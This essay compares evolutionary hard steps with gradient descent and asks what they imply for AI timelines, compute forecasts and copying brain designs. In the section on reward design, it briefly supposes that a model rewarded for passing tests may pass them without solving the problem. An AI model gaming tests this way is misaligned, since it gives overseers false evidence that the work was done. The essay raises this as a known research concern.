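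Mills and colleagues argue that the steps leading to humans took so long because each had to wait for a suitable environment, mainly for enough oxygen. Eukaryotes probably needed between 0.001 and 0.4 percent of today's oxygen level, which the air reached by about 2.2 billion years ago. Long-term human settlement needs 53 to 59 percent, which became reliable only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. Open fires need nearly 88 percent. In Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*, Mills says Carter's assumption that humans could have evolved at any time is "just wrong".

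These figures are a serious objection to treating Earth's whole history as time in which these steps could have happened. But an environmental requirement only sets the earliest date for a step. Oxygen may explain why there were no people a billion years ago, but it doesn't explain why none appeared in the first 399 million years after the air became breathable. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to Carter's model and have not refuted it.

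### How defenders of hard steps reply

Carter's 2007 paper had already replied to an earlier version of the oxygen argument. He argued that life produced the oxygen, so the wait for oxygen may have been a wait for a biological hard step, such as the evolution of photosynthesis in cyanobacteria. He also followed the palaeontologist William Schopf in suggesting that the evolution of sex led to more diverse life, which buried more carbon and left more oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues would answer that the rise of oxygen was only a matter of time if photosynthesis was easy to evolve, so the dispute depends on whether it was.

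Watson accepts the delays and adds them to the model. He estimates that oxygen-producing photosynthesis took about half a billion years to transform the air, and that large animals appeared more than a billion years after eukaryotes. If slow planetary changes take time D out of a window of length L, the time left after n hard steps averages (L − D)/(n + 1). With 1.5 billion years of delay in a 5.5-billion-year window and a billion years left, n falls to 3. Watson's fuller calculation gives two or three hard steps.

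In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to Mills and colleagues, Hanson grants that any single step might have waited for the right environment. He finds it hard to explain without hard steps, though, why the intervals between steps are similar to one another and to the time that remains. He calls this a remarkable coincidence, but it is a fairly loose one, since the intervals differ by a factor of two or three, and planets and stars change over billions of years. He adds that something must explain why no civilisation has visibly spread through space. But the obstacle could come after the stage humans have reached, so the absence of visible civilisations is poor evidence that intelligence was hard to evolve.

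Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the average wait for each of four steps: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence. They began by treating every order of magnitude for the wait as equally plausible, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10<sup>19</sup> years. Under these assumptions, there was an 18 percent probability that the steps happen fast enough for a planet like Earth to have more than a 1 percent chance of completing all four. After they accounted for the fossil dates and the selection effect, that probability fell to 0.03 percent.

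They also tested the oxygen argument by allowing land vertebrates to evolve only in the last 800 million years and intelligence only after them. Fast rates became more likely, but more than 60 percent of the probability still went to rates at which intelligence has less than one chance in a trillion. That share depends heavily on the choice to allow waits of 10<sup>19</sup> years, because the dates can count against fast rates but can't distinguish slow rates from extremely slow ones.

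Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, many old Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their air. Watson predicts that telescopes may find planets with air like the early Earth's, but probably none with air as rich in oxygen as ours.

### When an early design blocks a better one

Shulman and Bostrom's dead-end case, in which an early kind of nervous system shuts out a more promising one, combines blocking with Carter's selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, built a mathematical model that can describe such cases. If the better design arises at a rate λ and the blocking design at a rate θ, the better one comes first with probability

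λ / (λ + θ).

Suppose that the better design would arise 0.001 times in an average habitable period and the blocking design 100 times. The better design then arises first on about one planet in 100,000. On those planets it appears after a hundredth of the habitable period on average, because otherwise the blocking design would have arisen first. Observers there would see a step that happened almost at once and might conclude that it was easy.

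Catastrophes that undo an innovation have a similar effect. A fragile early form of life has to become resilient before the next disaster, so the hard steps that make it resilient happen in quick succession on any planet where it survives. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall conclude that researchers may have overlooked hard steps by looking only for slow, evenly spaced ones. The warning is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both slow and fast steps can now count as hard.

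The dead-end case also weakens the evidence from clever animals. Shulman suggests in his slides that the common ancestor of octopuses, crows and elephants may have had a brain design that happened to be easy to extend, in which case all these animals would owe their intelligence to the same piece of luck.

This kind of dead end should be a small problem for engineers. An animal with a promising but primitive nervous system has to compete for food with animals whose brains already work well, but a laboratory can keep a poor prototype running for years alongside a better product if someone pays for it. Engineers would still find a complex design hard to finish.

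### The chance of a delay for AI

Most candidate hard steps are irrelevant to building AI, because programming a computer doesn't require making a chloroplast or a complex cell. A hard step in the evolution of brains and thought would be relevant. By the even-spacing argument, at most one or two hard steps fit into the last 500 million years, although catastrophes could have allowed more.

The selection effect matters for forecasts that use evolution to estimate how much computation AI will take. Some forecasters treat the total computation of evolution on Earth as an upper limit, on the grounds that engineers could rerun natural selection. But a rerun could take far more computation than the original if the original was lucky. In Hanson's lock example, a person who opened all five locks would have spent about 0.76 hours on them, but someone repeating the task without that luck would need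 an average of 111 hours. The correction applies only to the hard steps that the rerun has to repeat, so it shrinks if engineers start with working artificial neurons and vanishes if they don't rerun evolution.

Suppose the evolution of intelligence had exactly one hard step. The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration and ignores what AI systems can already do. It divides the possible causes of the difficulty into an accident, a narrow fitness valley and a complex design, and assigns each a probability of seriously delaying engineers. Crossing a narrow valley also depends on chance, but it has its own row because engineers would still have to work out which changes to combine, whereas they could often get past an accident by arranging the event on purpose or imitating its result.

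| Cause of the hard step | Probability of this cause | Chance that it seriously delays engineers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Fitness valley | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Complexity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.23 |

The chance of a serious delay is 23 percent, and more than three-quarters of it comes from complexity. If the probability of complexity rises to 0.6 and the probabilities of accidents and valleys fall to 0.2 each, the total becomes 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.36, or 39 percent. In the original table, doubling the chances of delay for accidents and valleys raises the total only to 28 percent, while halving the chance of delay for complexity lowers it to 14 percent.

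Evidence that a hard step happened therefore matters less for AI than evidence about what the step produced, and Carter's model can provide only the first kind. The total also assumes that a hard step happened. If the chance of that is one half, the first figure falls from 23 percent to 11.5 percent, not counting delays from abilities that evolved easily but are hard to engineer.

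## Whether gradient descent meets the same obstacles

Complexity accounts for most of the risk in that estimate, but engineers no longer work out every part of a complex AI system. They leave most of it to gradient descent, which, like natural selection, takes small steps without a plan. If gradient descent gets stuck in the same places, a step that was hard for evolution may be hard for AI too. Both searches stall when partial solutions bring no benefit, but gradient descent avoids several of selection's other obstacles and gets much more information from each trial.

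### One step of each search

To train a language model, a program gives it some text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The lower the probability the model assigned to the token that follows, the larger the error. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. This takes only about twice as much computation as the prediction, even with a trillion parameters.

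The nearest equivalent in natural selection is the life of one organism. The organism leaves some number of offspring, which depends on all its genes and on weather, predators and luck. That number doesn't indicate which gene to change, or how. Selection separates helpful changes from harmful ones only across many organisms and many generations.

Selection also shaped the rules by which a brain grows and learns, whereas gradient descent sets a network's connections directly. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) estimate that the human genome could hold at most 6 billion bits and probably holds far less. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, so genes cannot specify them one by one. A training run therefore corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood, so any comparison is loose.

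Gradient descent can pass through intermediates that don't work, because a half-trained model that writes nonsense, like any laboratory prototype, doesn't have to survive or compete. But each adjustment has to reduce the error, at least on average, so gradient descent still needs a downward slope to follow.

Selection can also change many traits at once in a sexual population that already has a lot of genetic variation. The geneticist Russell Lande showed in 1979 that the average traits of such a population move along the slope of the fitness landscape, at a speed that depends on the heritable variation in each direction. This is quite close to gradient descent, but selection only makes existing gene variants more or less common, and new ones still have to arise by mutation.

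### How much selection learns per generation

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay tried to measure the speed of selection in bits. He imagined a genome with G positions, each either good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good ones. In every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. He found that the population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but about √G bits with sexual recombination.

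The number of good positions in a random genome of G bits has a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the half of the population with the fewest good positions raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G, and recombination then restores much of the lost variation. A genome of 100 million bits therefore gains about 4,000 bits in the first generation.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls MacKay's additive model of fitness absurd. A protein folds as a whole, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes does, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. He defends his 1995 limit of roughly log<sub>2</sub>(n/2) bits per generation for a species with n offspring per couple, which is one bit if couples have four. All of an animal's traits share this total. If the human brain gained less than one bit per generation over the past two million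 years, at 25 years per generation it gained less than 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Worden concludes that human brains contain little new design information compared with what mammalian brains already had.

His objection to MacKay is only partly convincing. MacKay's model removes the less fit half, so only the fitness ranking matters, and multiplying many small effects can give the same ranking as adding them (the logarithm of a product is a sum). The fast rate therefore still holds if each bad position only weakens the organism, but not if one bad position cancels the benefit of all the good ones, as in a deep fitness valley.

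Hledík and colleagues prove a more general bound. In each generation, the information that selection adds to the state of a population is at most

kNC,

where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures how unequal fitness is. When selection is weak, C is about V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance in relative fitness. A sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.01 could then gain up to 144 bits per generation. Populations come close to the bound only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection can yield as little as one bit per unit of C, which is why models that left out chance, including Worden's, gave much stricter limits.

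Training gives a language model far more information than natural selection gives a genome. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token carried 2 bits that the model could not have predicted, the total was 30 trillion bits. Most of this was detail not worth keeping, such as which name came next in a story. But even one part in a thousand would be 30 billion bits, five times as much as a human genome could hold.

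### Mutations that add up to a gradient

Despite these differences, random mutation can reproduce the path of gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a very simple form of evolution, in which a program adds a small random number to every parameter of a network and keeps the change only if the error does not rise. If the random numbers have standard deviation σ and the error is U, the parameters x move on average at the rate

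dx/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇U/|∇U|,

where ∇U is the gradient. This is gradient descent with steps of fixed length. If the program also accepts some harmful changes, with a probability that falls exponentially as the harm grows, the average path becomes ordinary gradient descent. Single runs wander randomly around that path.

Whitelam and colleagues compared mutation with gradient descent by training networks to draw a sine curve. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent. So did the average of 100 runs for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Mutation can therefore follow a gradient without calculating it, but the match holds only for small mutations. The result also covers only one network evolving alone, without recombination or competition.

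Mutation needs far more computation than gradient descent, however. In the larger network, a random mutation has a typical length of √7,489 × σ, or about 87σ, but moves the network only about 0.4σ in the useful direction. The rest is sideways movement, which usually does harm if the steps are large. In an idealised landscape that curves upward equally in all N directions, a mutation of the best size gains on average only about 1/(2.5N) as much as one gradient step. With a billion parameters, mutation would need roughly 2.5 billion trials to match a single gradient step. Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three trials, so mutation needs nearly a billion times as much computation as backpropagation.

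### Saddles and connected solutions

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points hinder gradient descent in neural networks more than poor local minima, which researchers had long suspected were the main danger. At a saddle point the slope is zero, as it is at a minimum, but the error still falls in at least one direction. If each direction at a flat point were equally likely to curve up or down, a network with 100 parameters would have about one minimum for every 10<sup>30</sup> flat points. Real directions are not independent, but related models from physics suggest that flat points with high error usually have many directions in which the error falls. The error changes so little near a saddle point that training can slow greatly and appear to have reached a minimum.

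The half-built radio illustrates the difference between a saddle and a valley. Its benefit was bAR, where A is how reliably animals transmit and R is how reliably they respond. Suppose A and R are parameters of a network and neither carries a penalty. The point where both are zero is a saddle, because changing either one alone does nothing but raising both helps. If both start at 0.01, gradient descent makes each grow as e<sup>bt</sup>, and they reach 1 at time 4.6/b. Starting both at one millionth only triples the time. This is one reason engineers start networks with small random parameters instead of zeros.

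If A and R are also penalized, as they were in the animals, gradient descent pushes small values of both back down and gets stuck just as natural selection does. Large networks therefore still have fitness valleys, but they have so many parameters that there is often a way around, as in Gavrilets's landscapes.

Experiments on mode connectivity suggest that ways around such obstacles are common. Researchers train two networks from different random starting points and look for a path between their parameters along which the error stays low. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reports nearly flat paths between image classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the work to generative models and to models that learn by contrasting examples. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), networks all along the path were at least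 99.85 percent accurate at adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97.

Low-error paths between solutions usually have to curve. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a high barrier on the straight line between two solutions, but no rise in error along a simple curve. Part of the barrier comes from how engineers number the neurons. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behaviour, so a layer of 32 neurons has about 10<sup>35</sup> equivalent arrangements. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight paths often appear once researchers allow for such symmetries.

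This evidence has limits. Many of the early experiments used small datasets, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026). *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) found poorly connected solutions for some combinations of network width and batch size. Even when a path exists, training may not follow it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) found that the low-error region tends to narrow between solutions, so the random noise in training pushes networks back towards the solutions at either end. Biologists likewise cannot assume that a population will take an uphill path just because one exists.

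More importantly, these paths connect networks that already work, so they don't show that training will get from a poor design to a good one, or from one kind of ability to another.

### Parity, where partial answers earn nothing

Some tasks, such as sparse parity problems, have no slope for gradient descent to follow. Suppose someone secretly picks 5 positions in a 50-bit string, then labels random strings 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 positions from 50, so specifying the right set takes only about 21 bits of information.

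If a learner guesses four of the five positions correctly, the parity of those four bits still matches the label exactly half the time, because the missing fifth bit is as likely to flip the answer as not. Every wrong set of positions scores 50 percent, however close it is to the right one, so the score improves only when all five positions are correct.

Neural networks can still learn sparse parities, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Their networks' accuracy often stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. A neuron that adds up all 50 bits responds very slightly to many combinations of them, so the gradient contains a weak signal from the right set. With n bits and k relevant ones, the signal shrinks roughly as 1/n<sup>(k−1)/2</sup>, which is 1 in 2,500 for 5 relevant bits out of 50. Detecting it above random noise takes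 about 2,500<sup>2</sup>, or 6 million, examples, so gradient descent does no better than trying every set.

An engineer who recognises the problem can solve it with high-school algebra. Each example is an equation in which the chosen bits add up to an odd or even number. About 60 equations determine all 50 unknowns, and a computer can solve them almost instantly. This method fails if some labels are wrong, and cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption that nobody can solve large noisy parities quickly.

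### Rewarding the simpler terms

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The Staircase Property*, studied functions that contain a hard parity together with simpler versions of it. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, a parity is a product of bits, and a staircase with five steps is

f = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub>x<sub>5</sub>.

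The last term alone is as hard to learn as before. But x<sub>1</sub> is correlated with the answer by itself, so a learner can find it by checking each of the 50 bits. It can then find x<sub>2</sub> by checking the product of x<sub>1</sub> and each of the other 49, and so on. Abbe and colleagues proved that a form of gradient descent can learn such functions efficiently, using a network suited to the task.

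| Approach | Task | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Try every set of five | Parity alone | 2,118,760 sets |
| Gradient descent | Parity alone | 6 million examples |
| Add one bit at a time | Staircase | 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 = 240 checks |
| Solve the equations | Parity alone, correct labels | 60 examples |

Likewise, the Avida populations evolved the hardest function only when simpler ones also earned a reward. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) later considered staircases with missing steps. Their analysis suggests that if a learner has to find L new variables at once, where L is at least two, training time grows roughly as n<sup>L</sup>. With 50 bits, each extra variable in the largest jump multiplies the time by about 50. The penalty in the valley example has the same form, but with a factor of a million for each extra harmful mutation.

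Changing the examples can create a slope even when the function has no simpler terms. Suppose 90 percent of the bits are +1 instead of half, so each has an average of 0.8. The covariance between a relevant bit and the label is then 0.8<sup>4</sup> × (1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.15, while for an irrelevant bit it is zero. A few hundred examples are enough to tell the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved that training on such uneven data first and ordinary data later can speed up the learning of parities. The person choosing the data does not need to know which five bits matter.

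### A theory of what can evolve

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant compared evolution with machine learning more formally in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism's genes compute a response to its surroundings, such as whether to make a protein when certain chemicals are present. An ideal function gives the best response in every situation, and the organism's performance is how closely its responses match the ideal ones on average. In each generation the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and each is tested on a limited number of experiences. Selection picks a mutant that performs better or, if there is none, one that performs about equally well.

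Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if some mutation scheme always gets close to the ideal function within a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. He showed that simple rules such as "make the protein only if chemicals A, B and C are all present" are evolvable when each chemical is present half the time, independently of the others.

Vitaly Feldman proved in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that evolvability in this sense is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning. The learner proposes functions and gets only a measurement, to within a small error, of how well each one correlates with the right answers, without seeing individual examples. One direction of the proof is straightforward because testing a mutant amounts to measuring such a correlation. For the other direction, Feldman designed mutations that store the learner's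 intermediate results in the genome. Which mutant survives then records the result of the latest measurement.

Gradient descent fits the same description when the error is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. The gradient then has two parts, one that doesn't depend on the correct answers and one that is a correlation with them. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can efficiently learn general parities, in which any number of the bits may matter, because almost every proposed function's correlation with the correct answers is too close to zero to be informative.

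The equivalence is weaker evidence about real brains and AI systems than it sounds. Feldman's mutations are far more convenient than those of DNA, and two methods can both be "efficient" in this sense even if one is a billion times slower. Gradient descent can also escape the restriction in principle. Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed that gradient descent on a specially prepared network can imitate any efficient learning method, including one that solves parities, if it uses one example at a time and very precise arithmetic. But a designer has to do the hard part, which is preparing that network.

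What can evolve also depends on the form of the feedback. Feldman showed in 2011 that rules such as "A, B and C must all be true" are not evolvable across all environments if selection counts only right and wrong answers. With graded feedback such as squared error, a broad class of threshold rules becomes evolvable in any environment where few cases are borderline. Engineers usually train networks on graded errors, whereas natural selection may give no advantage to a near miss, such as almost escaping a predator.

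### The cost of repeating evolution

Engineers could avoid the question of what gradient descent can find by rerunning natural selection on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what this would cost. They started with 10<sup>19</sup> insects, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, depending on the level of detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, they concluded, a computer would need 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. (Multiplying their own figures gives 10<sup>34</sup> at the low end, but the difference hardly affects the comparison below.)

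Over a year, that adds up to between 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers seldom publish such figures for their newest models, but electricity use gives a rough upper limit. A data centre that supplies one gigawatt to recent chips could perform around 10<sup>28</sup> useful operations in a year, so the largest training runs of 2026 probably used no more than that. Even the lowest estimate for evolution is about 30 billion times higher than this limit.

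Models trained on this scale can finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Engineers produced these abilities without repeating the evolution of nervous systems, so if that evolution involved hard steps, they did not need the computation to repeat those steps. This does not show that the steps were easy to evolve, because the models learned largely by imitating text from people whose brains had already evolved. It also does not show how much computation it would take to produce the abilities that models still lack.

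Shulman and Bostrom expected directed design to need far less computation than evolution, but could not say whether the difference would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of its selection is for success in contests between immune systems and parasites. An engineer can leave out both. The comparison with current models suggests a reduction of at least ten orders of magnitude for the abilities those models have, although part of it comes from training on human text.

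### Evolutionary search returns

Evolutionary methods have also come back into use, mostly on models that gradient descent has already trained. In an evolution strategy, a program makes many copies of a model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, scores them all and moves the original towards the copies that did best. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) improved language models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies per step, although by the earlier arithmetic this should be hopeless for billions of parameters. They also did better than standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle.

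The likely explanation is that the earlier arithmetic assumed a landscape that curves equally in all directions. In a trained model, most changes barely affect performance on a given task, so far fewer directions matter than there are parameters. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further. They sampled random changes around a trained model, kept the best few and combined their answers by vote. For large models, this worked about as well as standard methods, but around small models useful changes were very rare. So the first round of training seems to put a large model in a region where even blind search works.

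Evolution strategies can also train models from scratch. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) ran large populations with much less computation and trained a small language model that used only integer arithmetic, which ordinary gradients do not handle well. This shows that backpropagation isn't strictly necessary, but not that the largest models could be trained without it.

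Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs instead of parameters (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes, the test scores the results, and the good ones go into a database for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, recovering about 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

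The language model makes this search very different from natural selection. It has learned how lines of code depend on one another, so it can change ten lines together and cross a fitness valley that would trap a search through single random edits. Selection still contributes, since results got worse when the team made the model start from the original program every time.

The database can also preserve an unpromising intermediate. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite its own software and kept an archive of earlier versions. The agent's score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent, and some ancestors of the best version scored worse than their parents.

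Later systems need fewer trials or learn as they search. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) improved on the best known packing of 26 circles in a square after about 150 trials. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues updated the language model by gradient descent while it worked on a single problem, and beat AlphaEvolve's result on a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All these systems need a test that scores attempts automatically. If the test gives every failed attempt the same score, the search has to rely on what the language model has already learned.

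### What people supply

The computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli described this difficulty in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (2000), using the example of evolving a camera from assorted materials. A camera needs a lens, a shutter, a way to move the film and a box that keeps out light. A score based only on finished photographs gives the search no guidance until all these parts work together. An engineer can reward the parts in a sensible order, but then has to know roughly what a camera looks like and how to build one. Toffoli argued that there is little point in evolving an object unless writing the score takes much less knowledge than designing it.

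Next-token prediction largely meets this objection. The people who train a language model apply the same score throughout, without listing the stages between spelling and reasoning, and the text contains easy patterns as well as hard ones. A model can reduce its error first by learning which words are common, then grammar, and later how to follow an argument. This looks like a staircase, although nobody has shown that human language has the mathematical property that Abbe and colleagues studied.

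People still choose the architecture, which determines whether the error signal reaches the early layers. If each layer of a network halves the signal, only about one part in 10<sup>15</sup> is left after 50 layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Researchers found, partly by trial and error, that adding a direct connection around each layer largely removes the problem. Gradient descent could not have made that change, because it adjusts the parameters of a given network, and a missing connection has no parameter to adjust.

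Developers also choose the order of training. They may begin with general text, move on to worked solutions and then set problems that the model can solve only some of the time. Such problems are useful because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly bring no reward. Worked solutions can raise the success rate enough for rewards to guide the search. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a version of this for parities, which become learnable when the training data include the running total after each bit.

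Competition can present problems in a suitable order without a teacher. Toffoli thought natural selection worked fastest in arms races, where a tree that grows taller becomes the next obstacle for its neighbours. Game-playing programs that train against copies of themselves get the same benefit, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. But the rules of the game still have to define winning.

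Rewards are easiest to write for tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Even then, a model rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, much as Toffoli feared that evolution would produce something that looks like a camera but doesn't take pictures. For long scientific projects, the final result may take years to judge, and experts disagree about which early signs deserve credit. Gradient descent can adjust a trillion parameters, but for such tasks people first have to find a measure that improves as the model gets closer to the goal.

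## Copying a solution that evolution has already found

A finished example can give designers a way to measure progress that they would otherwise lack. In Toffoli's example of evolving a camera, photographs give no guidance until every part works. But someone who already owns a camera can take out its lens, fit a home-made one and see whether the pictures stay sharp. They can improve the lens by itself because the rest of the camera works. Engineers trying to build intelligence have brains as working examples, although they can't swap the parts of a brain as freely as those of a camera.

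### What a working example provides

A working example proves that a solution exists. The selection effect doesn't weaken this proof, because brains work no matter how lucky their evolution was. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so physics allows at least one thinking device that small and efficient. The brain's existence doesn't show how long engineers will take to build another.

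Damage to a working example can show what its parts do. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still learn new movements, so the brain must handle these two kinds of memory at least partly separately.

Having an example to copy also makes the search much shorter. Finding one useful pair of mutations in a genome of a million letters could mean testing 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> pairs. Someone with the improved genome could find both differences by comparing it with the old one, which takes a million comparisons. More generally, a blind search for a design that takes n bits to specify may need 2<sup>n</sup> tries, while the work needed to read the design from an example grows roughly in proportion to n.

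Copying therefore removes most of the difficulty of a chance-event hard step. A complexity hard step remains difficult, because n is large and someone still has to build what the n bits describe. Genetic engineers who borrow an enzyme avoid much of that work because living cells read the gene and make the protein, but no machine reads a description of a brain and builds it. How much work copying takes depends on whether engineers need only a principle, a general architecture or the full structure.

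### Flight without flapping

Engineers may need to copy only a little of what evolution found, as with flight, which Moravec used as an analogy for AI. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and separate paddles to push it forward. Birds use their wings for both jobs, which suits an animal that has muscles and no freely turning shaft. An engineer with an engine and a propeller can use a separate part for each job.

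The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv<sup>2</sup>SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing's area and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. Feathers and flapping don't appear in the formula, except through their effects on these quantities. Clément Ader copied more than he needed. His steam-powered *Éole* had folding wings modelled on a bat's, and in 1890 it rose about 20 centimetres and travelled about 50 metres without effective control.

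The Wright brothers started from the lift measurements of Otto Lilienthal, who had studied birds and made about 2,000 glides. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They tested up to 200 small wings in a wind tunnel and found that a long-accepted constant for air pressure was too high by about half. Orville Wright later compared learning about flight from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because you notice the important details only once you know what to look for.

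Flight is a good precedent for copying a principle, but people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, which also required light engines and careful measurements. Flight may also be unusually easy to copy, because a few quantities determine whether a wing can carry a load. Nobody has found a comparably short formula for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers can't tell from an evolved solution which route is easiest.

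### From a cat's brain to image recognition

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, copied part of the brain's architecture. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, responded to the same angle over a range of places. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

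Kunihiko Fukushima used this idea in a computer model, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer of units detected the same small patterns all over an image, and the next layer responded even if a pattern had shifted slightly. Repeating these two layers let the network recognise larger shapes. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to recognise handwritten digits. Units that detected the same pattern shared their weights, so the network's 64,660 connections needed only 9,760 adjustable numbers. A much larger convolutional network won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

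Convolutional networks took only part of their design from biology. Backpropagation did not come from Hubel and Wiesel's work, and neurons have no known way of keeping thousands of distant connections identical, as these networks do. Engineers might also have found the architecture without studying cats, since an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, compares the repeated wiring of a fly's eye to a specialised convolutional network. If flies and cats evolved this pattern separately, it probably has more to do with the demands of vision than with the peculiarities of one brain.

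Later designs are based less on biology. The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for translation, lets every word draw information from every other word, and its designers chose it partly because it trains quickly on parallel chips. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied a transformer to images cut into small squares. When they trained it on 1.3 million images, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million it matched or beat them. The convolutional architecture borrowed from biology had made up for a lack of data, and engineers could do without it once they had enough.

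### Forty years with the worm

Copying the full structure of a brain would not require knowing in advance which principle matters. It may also be the only way to get a machine whose abilities match a person's in every field. Shulman and Bostrom think other software is unlikely to match people this evenly, since it already exceeds them in many fields.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation of a brain as a model that gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, whatever happens inside. An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. It needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and enough information about the neurons to run the model.

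The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its connectome, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which connect cells electrically. The work took 15 years. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the task, so they traced neurons through printed images with coloured pens. They also combined slices from five worms, and later maps suggest that up to 40 or 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

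The map did not produce a working copy. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes wiring diagrams as probably necessary but perhaps not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. One reason is that a diagram doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts, and often doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

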